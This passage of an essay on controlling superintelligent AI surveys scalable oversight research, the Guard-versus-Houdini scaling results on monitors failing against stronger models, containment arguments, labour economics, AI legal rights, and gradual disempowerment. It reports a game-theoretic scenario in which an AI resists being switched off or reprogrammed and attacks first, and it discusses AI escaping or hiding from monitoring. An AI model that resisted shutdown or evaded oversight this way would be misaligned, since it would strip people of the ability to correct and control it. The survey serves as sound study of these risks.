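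Irving and his co-authors proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who could otherwise check only NP problems could settle a class of questions that computer scientists believe is much larger. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

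Real debaters do not play perfectly. A dishonest debater might present an argument with a thousand plausible steps and one flaw. Its honest opponent may be sure there is a flaw but be unable to find it and show it to the judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites later work on the conditions under which debate leads to the right answer despite such arguments.

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2, which stood in for human supervisors. Although the labels included mistakes, GPT-4 often did better than the weaker model. It seems to have already learned a good deal about the tasks, so the labels mainly had to show it which task to do. With the best method, it reached about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, but it gained much less when it had to predict which chatbot answers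 people would prefer.

These models are now very old, but repeating the experiment with newer ones would not remove another limitation. Burns and his colleagues had the correct answers, so they could see when the student had outdone its teacher. If people trained a superintelligence on questions they couldn't answer themselves, they might not be able to tell whether it had learned to give the true answer or the one its teachers would have given.

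### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a weaker model's chance of successful oversight depends on the capability gap. They set language models against each other in four games. In each game, a "Guard" tried to catch or stop a "Houdini", and every model received a separate rating for each role, as chess players do. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

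chance that the Guard succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when its rating equals Houdini's, and a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, when Houdini's rating is 400 points higher.

Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In their model, a system needs a minimum general ability before it can play a game at all. Above that minimum, its skill rises steadily until it can't get any better, which happens quickly in noughts and crosses. They used the fitted lines to estimate the Guard's chances against a Houdini 400 points stronger in general ability.

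| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, who the secret killer is | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows, and for debate they approach 50%.

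All of these figures assume the best possible use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one, and so on. Whether such a chain helps depends on whether catching is easier than hiding. Suppose the full gap is 1,000 points, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's skill at both catching and hiding. Suppose also that catching is easier, giving the Guard a 600-point lead over a Houdini of equal general ability. In a single check across the whole gap, the Houdini is 400 points ahead, so the Guard has a 9% chance of success. If people divide the gap into five steps of 200 points, the Guard is 400 points ahead at every step and succeeds 10 times in 11. The chance that all five checks succeed is (10/11)^5, or about 62%.

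Without the 600-point advantage, the chain of five would do worse than a single check, succeeding about 0.08% of the time compared with about 0.3%.

Even 62% is very low by the standards of other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues mention that the United States requires a nuclear reactor's yearly chance of core damage to be less than 1 in 10,000. They also point out that the risk accumulates if people have to repeat the process. If oversight had a 5% chance of failing with each new generation of models, it would more likely than not have failed at least once by the 14th.

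The games were simple, and the Houdinis misbehaved only because they had been told to. The calculation also treats each check as independent, but a model that picked up a blind spot from the one that trained it might pass it on to the next. Every later check would then miss the same thing.

More recent results don't settle how well AI overseers will do. The reviewer in Vaid's experiments was good at spotting violations of a clear rule, approving only one of 172 cheats. But in Epoch's tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people, a bias that would make them worse judges. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers a method with formal guarantees for agents that take many steps. It uses conformal techniques, which set a threshold from past cases to limit the rate of errors in new ones. Such guarantees usually require the new cases to resemble the old ones,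 and a much more capable machine may do things that nobody has seen before.

At a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers, officials and company staff agreed on priorities for AI safety research. They warned that debate and similar methods might not work for superhuman systems, and that nobody has verified that the AI overseers are aligned. Companies already use AI for much of their internal safety testing, so their staff may struggle to understand the oversight system they are responsible for. The participants also noted that better oversight could increase risk if companies used it to build systems that people can't reliably monitor.

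### The argument that containment is incomputable

Some writers think they can prove that no method of control will work. Rudnick argues that anyone who can limit what a superintelligence does must be at least as intelligent as it is, so by definition no human can. He admits that a parasitic fungus can control an ant, which is more intelligent than the fungus, but replies that his premise applies only to superintelligences. Restricting the premise in this way avoids the counterexample but gives no reason to accept the premise.

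Alfonseca and colleagues have a more serious argument, based on the halting problem. This is the problem of deciding, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues use his result as follows:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could examine any program and its input, and always say correctly whether running it would harm people.
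2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and never gets round to it if T runs forever.
4. So Harm could tell us whether T stops, whatever T is.
5. Turing proved that no program can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is valid, but it does not depend on how intelligent the machine is. It applies equally to a laptop, which can also run any program within the limits of its memory. Alfonseca and colleagues extend the proof to superintelligence by assuming that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world.

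*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that people need to predict only the program they are building, not every possible program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Designers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

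One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before it stops. In 2021, nobody knew whether about 40 machines with five internal states would ever stop, so the five-state record was uncertain. Although no general method can identify busy beavers of every size, an online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

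The theorem also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. People could use a more cautious checker that lets a program run only if it comes with a proof that it is harmless, and a proof checker accepts that proof. This would block many harmless programs, but it would never let through a program that was harmful by the definition people gave it. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the machine has to find the proof and people only have to check it.

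Alfonseca and colleagues object that formal verification works only for very restricted programs and inputs, and that a machine under such restrictions couldn't help much with epidemics, poverty or climate change. They may be right about the available methods, but their objection doesn't follow from their theorem. They also concede that people could approximate a solution with an error rate that is very small but never zero. People already accept such risks when they install apps on their phones.

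Alfonseca and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that someone can write perfectly reliable rules against harm in a programming language. That assumption hides a bigger difficulty, because nobody has a definition of harm comparable to the one physicists already had for Yang–Mills theory, and five experts still had to strengthen a formal statement about that theory. CSER also accepts that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice, even when prediction is possible in principle.

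### Decisions that lack a quick test

People can't check an economic policy with a proof checker, and its results are slow to appear. Suppose a machine recommends a tax reform that it predicts will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. Suppose also that growth normally varies by about two points from one year to the next. Over n years, the chance variation in average growth is about 2/√n points. A common minimum for taking a result seriously is an effect twice as large as the chance variation, so voters would have to wait 64 years. Even then, the result would be reliable only if nothing else that affects growth had changed.

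A government could get an answer sooner for some policies by trying them in a few regions first, though it can't do this with a national interest rate or a trade treaty. It could also ask the machine to predict next quarter's prices and employment, then check the predictions against the results. This would build up a track record quite quickly, but only in forecasting. A machine could forecast very well and still recommend a policy that hurts people whom voters would have wanted to protect.

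A second machine could criticise the first one's plan, but this kind of debate works best when the argument depends on a fact the judge can look up, like the invoice on page 212. Arguments about tax often depend on what would have happened under a different policy, which nobody can look up. They also involve disagreements about how much growth is worth giving up for greater equality, which checking cannot settle.

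Voters manage without being able to properly test their ministers' economic policies, partly because a finance minister pays the taxes she sets. Her opponents also understand economics about as well as she does, so they can explain to voters what she has left out. A superintelligence would not pay the taxes it set, and no human opponent would understand its plan well enough to say what was missing.

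## Whether superior machines would still need people

A strike by train drivers puts pressure on managers because the trains stop running. People with little other power often have influence in this way, by withholding something that others need. Samuel Butler expected his machines to treat people kindly because they would need human help. A superintelligence might be able to do without people altogether, which leads to an objection to human control:

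1. People can influence those more powerful than themselves largely because the powerful need their cooperation.
2. A machine that could do everything people do would not need their cooperation.
3. So people would have little influence over such a machine.

A machine could need people for their labour, for its own upkeep or for their consent. Suppose a machine runs a city's hospitals. It may need nurses to do work it can't do itself, and technicians to keep the power on and replace broken chips. It may also need patients who agree to treatment, a legal right to use the buildings, and a public that accepts its decisions. These needs could end at different times. Robot nurses would replace the human nurses, but the machine would still depend on its technicians.

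### Trade with a better worker

Economists have a well-known reply to the second premise, at least as far as labour is concerned. Someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything. Suppose an AI and a person can each write reports or cook meals:

| | Reports in an hour | Meals in an hour | Meals given up for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 200 | 2 |
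| Person | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The AI is better at both cooking and writing reports, but the person has a comparative advantage in cooking because she gives up only a tenth of a report to make a meal, while the AI gives up half a report.

If they trade at four meals a report, she can cook for an hour, swap four of her ten meals for a report and keep six. Without trade, the report would have taken her the whole hour, leaving no time to cook. The AI spends 36 seconds writing the report and receives four meals, when it could have cooked only two in that time. Any price between two and ten meals a report leaves both better off.

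The AI could cook her ten meals in three minutes. But if it can sell all the reports it writes at four meals each, it can earn 20 meals in that time by writing, so it would lose out by taking over her job.

That changes if people can cheaply run more copies of the AI. Suppose anyone can run a copy for 20 meals an hour, including chips and electricity. A copy can cook the ten meals she makes in an hour in three minutes, which costs one meal. A restaurant that owns its kitchen and ingredients will therefore pay her at most one meal an hour. Writing reports would pay her even less, since a copy can write one for a fifth of a meal.

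Someone who can cook ten meals an hour would work for one meal an hour because she lacks the kitchen and ingredients she would need to keep all ten. The first example treated ingredients as free, but once copies can do any amount of cooking, ingredients and kitchens limit the number of meals. The owners of the kitchens and ingredients then get nine-tenths of the value of each meal.

At one meal an hour, an eight-hour day earns her up to eight meals, enough to eat and have something left for rent. If copies become ten times cheaper to run, the same day earns her at most 0.8 of a meal. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking, and both she and the restaurant still gain from the trade, but she can't live on what she earns. The theory of comparative advantage shows that trade can leave both sides better off, but it doesn't guarantee that either side gets enough to live on.

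### The horse argument

In 2024, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more broadly against relying on trade with superintelligence, pointing out that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived. Suppose a horse costs $6 a day to feed and stable, and a tractor could do the same work for $2. The horse is still useful, but its owner saves $4 a day by replacing it, and more if the pasture can grow wheat. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to under 5 million by around 1960.

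Yudkowsky's other example was the European conquest of the Americas. Europeans could have grown richer by trading with Native Americans, but they often stood to gain more by taking the land. So trade protects people only if their work is worth more to the other side than the land, energy and materials they use, or if those things would be too hard or risky to take.

He was replying to people who expected superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine that collected all the rest would lose almost nothing by sparing our share. But the smallness of the loss doesn't give the machine a reason to accept it. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. To get their sunlight from such a machine by trade,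 people would have to use the light to make something the machine valued more than anything it could make with the same light.

A machine that cared even slightly about people might let them keep their sunlight, since it would give up so little by doing so. People might well get this lucky, but their survival would then depend on the machine's aims, and therefore on alignment, rather than on trade.

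Unlike the cook, the horse cannot refuse its owner's terms and leave. David Ricardo, who made the theory of comparative advantage famous in 1817, imagined England and Portugal trading cloth for wine. Each country could make both goods and could stop trading if the terms were bad. His theory assumes that both sides are free to refuse and will keep what they own if they do. The horse argument highlights that assumption more than it refutes the theory. People would be in the horse's position only if the machine could take what they owned.

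### Scarce machines, human services and ownership

One hopeful reply is that copies of an AI may stay scarce. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, draw on the economist Noah Smith's argument that superhuman machines may have better things to do than most human jobs. They explain that the outcome depends on which resource is scarce. If chips limit what an AI can do, it gains by hiring people, who don't run on chips, and it can pay them in food and energy. If energy is the limit, people use up what the AI lacks, so it has an incentive to take the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

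Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might overcome an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, leaving chips as the limit. That is possible, but the AI could also build more chips, and the factories and power stations would need land. The cook is safe while an hour of AI time is worth 400 meals, but she has no way to keep it worth that much.

People may also prefer to get some services from other people. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, give the example of sport, where spectators want to see human struggle and achievement. Chess players still draw audiences even though a program on a phone would beat any of them. This preference could keep many people in work, but only if the customers are also people with income to spend. Machines have no obvious reason to pay to watch people, though Salib and Goldstein speculate that a machine trained on human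 writing might come to like having people do certain things. A similar preference helped horses, whose numbers in the United States have partly recovered because people enjoy riding, but the riders decide how many horses there are.

Ownership offers better protection than either of these. Suppose the cook owns a kitchen and enough ingredients for 30 meals a day. She can run a copy for nine minutes in exchange for three meals and keep the other 27 without doing any work. As an employee she would earn eight at most. She can now live without anyone wanting her labour, as long as everyone, including the machines, respects her claim to the kitchen.

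### Wages in Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the most careful version of this reasoning for a whole economy. Its model has two main assumptions: that people learn how to get computers to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or "compute", and that total compute grows without limit. The valuable work includes physical work, which the computers do by controlling other machines.

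Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy needs more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, to keep growing. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality and crafts, can stay at the same level while everything else grows. In his model, machines eventually do every type of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.

Restrepo argues that comparative advantage would not reserve any essential jobs for people, because compute grows and the number of workers doesn't. If only people produced food, for example, the economy would have more and more of everything else but no more food. At some point it would become worthwhile to have machines produce food as well.

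From then on, an hour of human work is worth whatever it would cost to do the same work with compute. If all work is bottleneck work, then

output = A × (compute + human work measured in compute)

where A is the output that one unit of compute produces. Suppose that 100 units of compute could replace all human work. When the economy has 100 units of compute, people earn half of all income from their work. When it has 9,900 units, they earn 1%, although their total wages are the same as before. As compute keeps growing, labour's share of income approaches zero and nearly everything goes to the owners of compute.

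Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before the machines arrived. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and earn their old wages. Employers would therefore have to pay at least that much.

This proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. Restrepo accepts that it fails if the people in the zone have to compete with AI for something else, such as land. The cook has this problem, since she can't go back to cooking for herself without a kitchen. He answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that people would earn income from their land as well as their work. But the income from land would help only people who own land and can keep it. The result is also about total wages, so some workers could lose a great deal even if it holds.

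Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would benefit from full automation. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's workers already have partial automation and could lose by going further. He also assumes that competition gives workers the full value of what they add. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI could gain so much political power that workers would no longer receive that full value.

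Workers could be richer than they are now and still have almost no bargaining power, which matters more than wages for the question of control. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that in his future economy "we would not be missed". In the example with 9,900 units of compute, output would fall by only 1% if every worker in the world went on strike.

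### Power, chips and repairs

People might keep more bargaining power if some physical jobs are hard to automate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this possibility to Restrepo's equations. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, often take far more computation than things they find hard, such as mathematics. If machines can never do some essential physical job at any price, labour permanently keeps a fixed share of income. In Bara's example, that share is half.

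If a job can be automated but only with a great deal of compute, labour keeps its share only until enough compute is available. Bara supposes that physical work takes ten million times as much compute as mental work and that compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines then take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. If compute instead doubled every year, they would do so after about three and 27 years. The factor of ten million is a rough guess, so none of these dates is a forecast, but they show that even an enormous difference in the compute required may delay automation by only a few decades.

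To keep running without people, a machine would have to operate power stations, repair the grid and cool its data centres. It would also need new chips, and therefore mines, chemical plants and factories full of precise equipment that itself wears out. It would need robots to do all this work, and more robots to build and repair those. Nobody has built a set of machines that can do all of this without people. If robots could do 999 of the 1,000 essential jobs in a chip factory, the factory would still stop without people to do the last one.

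As of 2026, people still seem to have an advantage in much physical work. Salib and Goldstein judged in June that people are far better than AI at most tasks that involve handling complicated objects, such as folding laundry. They cite robots from 2022 and 2024, so their evidence is a little old, and they don't expect the advantage to last very long. Machines already do some physical jobs well, such as driving taxis in several cities and moving silicon wafers around chip factories, but they do them in places that people have mapped or built for them. Repairs are harder to automate because breakdowns often differ from one another.

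A superintelligence could probably design a good repair robot much sooner than anyone could build a million of them. In the meantime it would need human technicians, but this may give people less influence than it seems to. The machine could pay the technicians, or mislead them about what they were maintaining. If one refused, it could usually find another who needed the money. To have the influence that train drivers have when they strike, most of the technicians would have to refuse at once, and they would have to know they had a reason to.

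A data centre that loses electricity stops almost immediately unless it has its own supply, but chips wear out slowly. If 5% of them failed each year and nobody replaced any, about half would still be working after 13 years. People who stopped making chips to restrain a machine might therefore wait a long time for the shortage to hurt it, and in the meantime they would have no new chips for their own hospitals and phones. Cutting the power would work faster, but a capable machine would also have the most reason to prepare for that threat.

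### Consent and legal rights for AI

A machine needs people's consent only if their refusal would affect it. Today refusal would affect an AI a great deal, because it cannot own a computer or sign a contract and depends on a person or company to do these things for it. Salib and Goldstein argue that these legal limits make conflict more likely, and that people would be safer if the law gave some AI systems rights.

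They consider a capable AI whose aims differ from its owner's. The owner would like to switch it off or reprogram it, because an AI with more suitable aims would be more useful. The AI expects this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with made-up payoffs, listing the AI's first:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
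|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

A legal right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. People would have to give something up to respect it, so the AI would expect them to abandon it when that suited them. Salib and Goldstein instead propose the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI could then design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to use as it liked. They suppose each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

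Trading is then the best choice for each side as long as it expects the other to trade too, but a side that expects an attack still does best to attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights before AI is dangerous, to show that people intend to cooperate.

Their calculation assumes that trade will go on for long enough. They say that if the two sides cared less about later gains, more trades would be needed. But suppose that after every trade there is a 0.1% chance that trading ends, perhaps because the AI's owner goes bankrupt. Each side can then expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000, so attacking, which yields 5,000, looks better however patient that side is. With these payoffs, trade is the better choice only if the chance of it ending stays below 0.06% after each trade. The model also lets trade create new wealth indefinitely but gives the winner of a war a fixed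 prize, although the winner could use what it had seized to create wealth too.

Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. These results involve people of similar abilities, so they offer limited guidance about a superintelligence.

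Peace would not necessarily leave people in charge either. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer a peaceful division that gives each side more than that. If the AI instead has a 95% chance of winning, it can expect 76% from a war and people can expect 4%. A settlement that left people with 5% would still be better for both sides than fighting, but people would have very little say over the other 95%.

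Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to an AI so powerful that it could win a fight with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trade: "We are dead either way." They propose rights for machines of moderate power, which could do serious harm but would risk a lot in a fight. They also admit that such a machine might use its rights to get rich, use the money to become more powerful, and then attack when it no longer needed to trade. To prevent this, they would forbid it to improve itself without human oversight or to buy weapons, and they would deny it any general right to privacy or to make copies of itself. Enforcing these rules brings back the problem of monitoring a machine that may be able to hide what it does from people.

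Other critics fear that giving AI rights would take away the off switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026), which names the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari among these critics, argues that American law would still allow one. A state can already dissolve a corporation, so people could still end an AI's legal existence if it had corporate rights like those Salib and Goldstein propose. Even if the law treated some future AI as a person in the way it treats a human being, officials could suspend it and keep a complete copy, much as they can quarantine someone who is ill. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

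This answers the legal worry fairly well. It doesn't show that the machine would obey, although Alexander and Simon argue that an AI with rights to lose would have more reason to cooperate than one that expected deletion. Speed, which also concerned Norbert Wiener, could be another problem. Police can detain a suspect first and hold the hearing later, and the law would have to allow the same for a machine that could do a great deal of damage during a hearing.

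If the state can take an AI's rights away whenever it likes, though, the AI has less reason to rely on them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) lists this among the problems with giving AI the legal status of a corporation. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes much further, proposing that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the computers it needs, with no possibility of losing them. Such an AI would have little to fear from people, which might make it more peaceful, but people would give up most of their means of stopping it. They would also lose the income from owning it, which was the cook's best protection.

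### Owners, pensioners and children

Many people have a say in decisions without doing any work that others need. A woman who inherits shares in a company can vote to remove its directors, even if she has never visited it. The company spent the money it raised from those shares long ago and would run just as well without her. Pensioners have mostly stopped working, but they can vote governments out, and politicians try not to anger them.

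Children show that people can be well looked after without being needed, but being looked after is different from being in control. Children do little work and have no vote, yet most are safe because their parents love them and the law protects them, sometimes from their own decisions. Salib and Goldstein mention that most American states let children cancel contracts they have signed. But adults decide where children live and what they eat.

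Being needed doesn't guarantee control either. Farmers and armies needed horses badly in 1900, and slave-owners needed their slaves. The objection's first premise is too simple, because people's influence depends on whether they can refuse and on who will back them up if they do.

Many people protect the shareholder and the pensioners. Judges, police officers and company staff enforce the shareholder's rights, and they have reason to, since many of them own something too. Workers who pay for pensions expect to grow old, and many have parents who are already old. An individual can be safe without being needed because the people who protect her are needed. If machines replaced the judges, police officers and workers too, this protection would depend on what the machines were built to do.

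Corrigibility might be enough to keep people in control of machines that don't need them. A thermostat follows its dial without needing its owner, and a corrigible superintelligence would likewise accept correction from people who were of no use to it. Being needed protects people who aren't sure that their machines are corrigible, but they lose that protection as the machines improve. Even if a railway's machines do exactly as they are told, the train drivers lose their influence if the machines accept correction only from the managers.

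## Giving up control by choice or by degrees

People could lose their influence even if machines obeyed every order. Sam Altman described something like this at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, where he named three ways advanced AI frightened him. According to The Washington Times (2025), he said people were working to prevent the first two, criminals using AI and a rogue AI taking over. He did not say the same about the third, in which people rely on systems they can't understand and society "can just veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone meaning harm.

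In Altman's third case, nobody decides to give up control. Some people in the AI industry think that once machines are good enough, humanity should deliberately hand over its governing decisions to them.

### How people could lose influence gradually

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the question of why large institutions serve people at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

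1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions run on human work and thought.
3. AI will replace much of that work and thought.
4. The institutions will then have less reason to serve people, and people will have fewer ways to make them do so.
5. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those results more effectively.
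6. Because each institution affects the others, people could permanently lose their influence over all of them.

Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. If AI-run companies did most of the spending, factories would make more chips and cooling equipment and fewer things for people.

Managers may have to delegate to AI even if they would rather not. Suppose two delivery companies start at the same size. One keeps people in charge of routes and prices and grows by 5% a year, while the other leaves these decisions to AI and grows by 8%. After 25 years the second company is twice as big as the first, and after 50 years it is four times as big. The second company then carries most of the parcels, whatever its managers or customers think about human control.

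Countries compete in the same way. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued in the Financial Times for "non-human" corporations, citing the growth that early corporate capitalism brought. A column in The Irish Times, *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026), replied that the early corporations included the Dutch East India Company, which slaughtered the people of the Banda Islands for refusing to trade only with it. But if a country bans AI-run companies for this reason, they may set up across the border and undercut its own companies.

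States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament building. A government that got its money from AI companies and ran its army with machines would risk much less by ignoring its citizens, even if it still held elections.

Culture also depends on people. A song or a custom lasts only if somebody keeps repeating it, so a custom that ruins everyone who follows it tends to die out. If machines write most of the songs and news, and keep many people company, ideas can spread widely without doing their human audience any good.

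Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who noticed all this would need the state and public opinion to stop it, and that both would be weakening at the same time. A company that has replaced its staff can spend some of the savings on lobbying against limits on automation and on persuading voters that such limits are pointless. If it succeeds, it can automate more and spend more on the next campaign.

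Relative disempowerment means that people's share of influence shrinks, though they may still live well, while absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer secure what they need to live. Citizens of a rich country could lose much of their influence before they felt any discomfort.

### Doubts about the gradual account

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted and unchallenged. There is already some evidence against that assumption. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in the year in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Objecting to a nearby building is easier than refusing a cheaper delivery, but people seem unlikely to let AI advance for 50 years without protest.

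The claim that institutions serve people because the institutions need them is also open to doubt. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil can ignore their citizens, and many oil states are dictatorships. But Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. It was a stable democracy before it found the oil, so good institutions can apparently survive for at least half a century after a state's need for its citizens' taxes falls. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its courts, hospitals and army, and there is no example yet of what happens when a state doesn't need its people for taxes or for this work.

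AI could also gain power without people losing any, because power isn't a fixed quantity. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales asks what would have to be true for AI's gain in power to lead to a loss for people. A village's first telephone lets its people do more without reducing what anyone else can do. Similarly, a machine that reads medical scans gives doctors and patients more power over disease as long as they decide what to do with the results. They would lose power if the machine began to make decisions they wanted to make themselves, such as whether a risky operation is worth it.

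Another objection is that, if alignment goes well, honest and very capable AI advisers could warn people in time. But a warning doesn't help someone who would lose by acting alone. The delivery company that grows by 5% can see exactly what is happening to it. It needs an agreement that binds its rivals, and such agreements are possible. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though only a few companies made those chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. An agreement to keep people in charge of ordinary business decisions would have to cover nearly every company, and inspectors would struggle to tell a manager who decides from one who approves whatever the machine suggests.

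Gradual disempowerment is a serious possibility, but Kulveit and colleagues have not shown that it is the likely result. The outcome depends largely on whether voters and governments act while companies and armies still need people.

### What happens to people's skills

Researchers can already measure some kinds of dependence in individuals. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Patients were not assigned at random, so the two groups may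 have differed in other ways, but a drop of six percentage points in three months is large.

People who learn a skill with AI may never acquire it. In an experiment at Anthropic, published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The assistant had not made people significantly faster. Some people with the assistant did well on the quiz, mainly those who asked it to explain things instead of just having it write the code.

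Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement. By this test, the programmers' loss may be worse than the doctors', even though nobody's health depended on it. The doctors can look for growths with the AI's help, but programmers who can't find faults in code can't check what the AI has written.

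Sharma and colleagues used an automated method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let the AI make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day could still have tens of thousands of such cases daily. Some users sent romantic messages exactly as Claude had written them, and a few regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

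Among conversations that users had rated, the share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, because the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also rated conversations with at least a moderate risk more favourably than average, so companies that train models on what users like may be teaching the models to take over more of people's decisions. These ratings also suggest that some people hand over decisions because they want to.

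*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a scenario in which people leave more and more decisions to AI until deciding for themselves only makes their lives worse. Meanwhile, they lose the skills they would need to decide better. The paper compares their position to a conservatorship, in which a court gives one person control over another's affairs. Someone who wants to end a conservatorship usually has to show that they can manage their own affairs, which is hard to do after years without practice.

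### The argument for handing over control

If people really would decide worse than a machine, it is fair to ask why they should insist on deciding. Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an article for the news site Axios, attributes an answer to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others. They think that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it becomes irrational, or even unethical, to refuse to hand over control. As an argument:

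1. In some areas, AI will make better decisions than people.
2. In those areas, better decisions save lives.
3. It is wrong to let people die so that humans can go on making the decisions.
4. So in those areas it will be wrong for humans to keep control.

Supporters point to self-driving cars, which are probably their strongest case. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the self-driving taxi company Waymo published results for 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on the same kinds of road. Such crashes are rare, so the exact figure is uncertain, and Waymo was assessing its own cars. But about 40,000 people die on American roads every year. If every car were driverless and deaths fell by the same proportion, about 34,000 fewer people would die each year.

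The third premise is too strong. Most countries let people climb dangerous mountains, drink too much and refuse medical treatment, although some die as a result. But these people mainly risk their own lives, while a bad driver can also kill pedestrians. If driverless cars are that much safer, a person's enjoyment of driving is a poor reason to keep human drivers on busy roads.

People would also give up very little by letting machines drive. The passenger still chooses the destination, legislators write the traffic laws and a regulator can take the whole fleet off the road. The argument is a good reason to let machines drive, but governing a country involves the kinds of decisions that people would still be making.

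### From driving to governing

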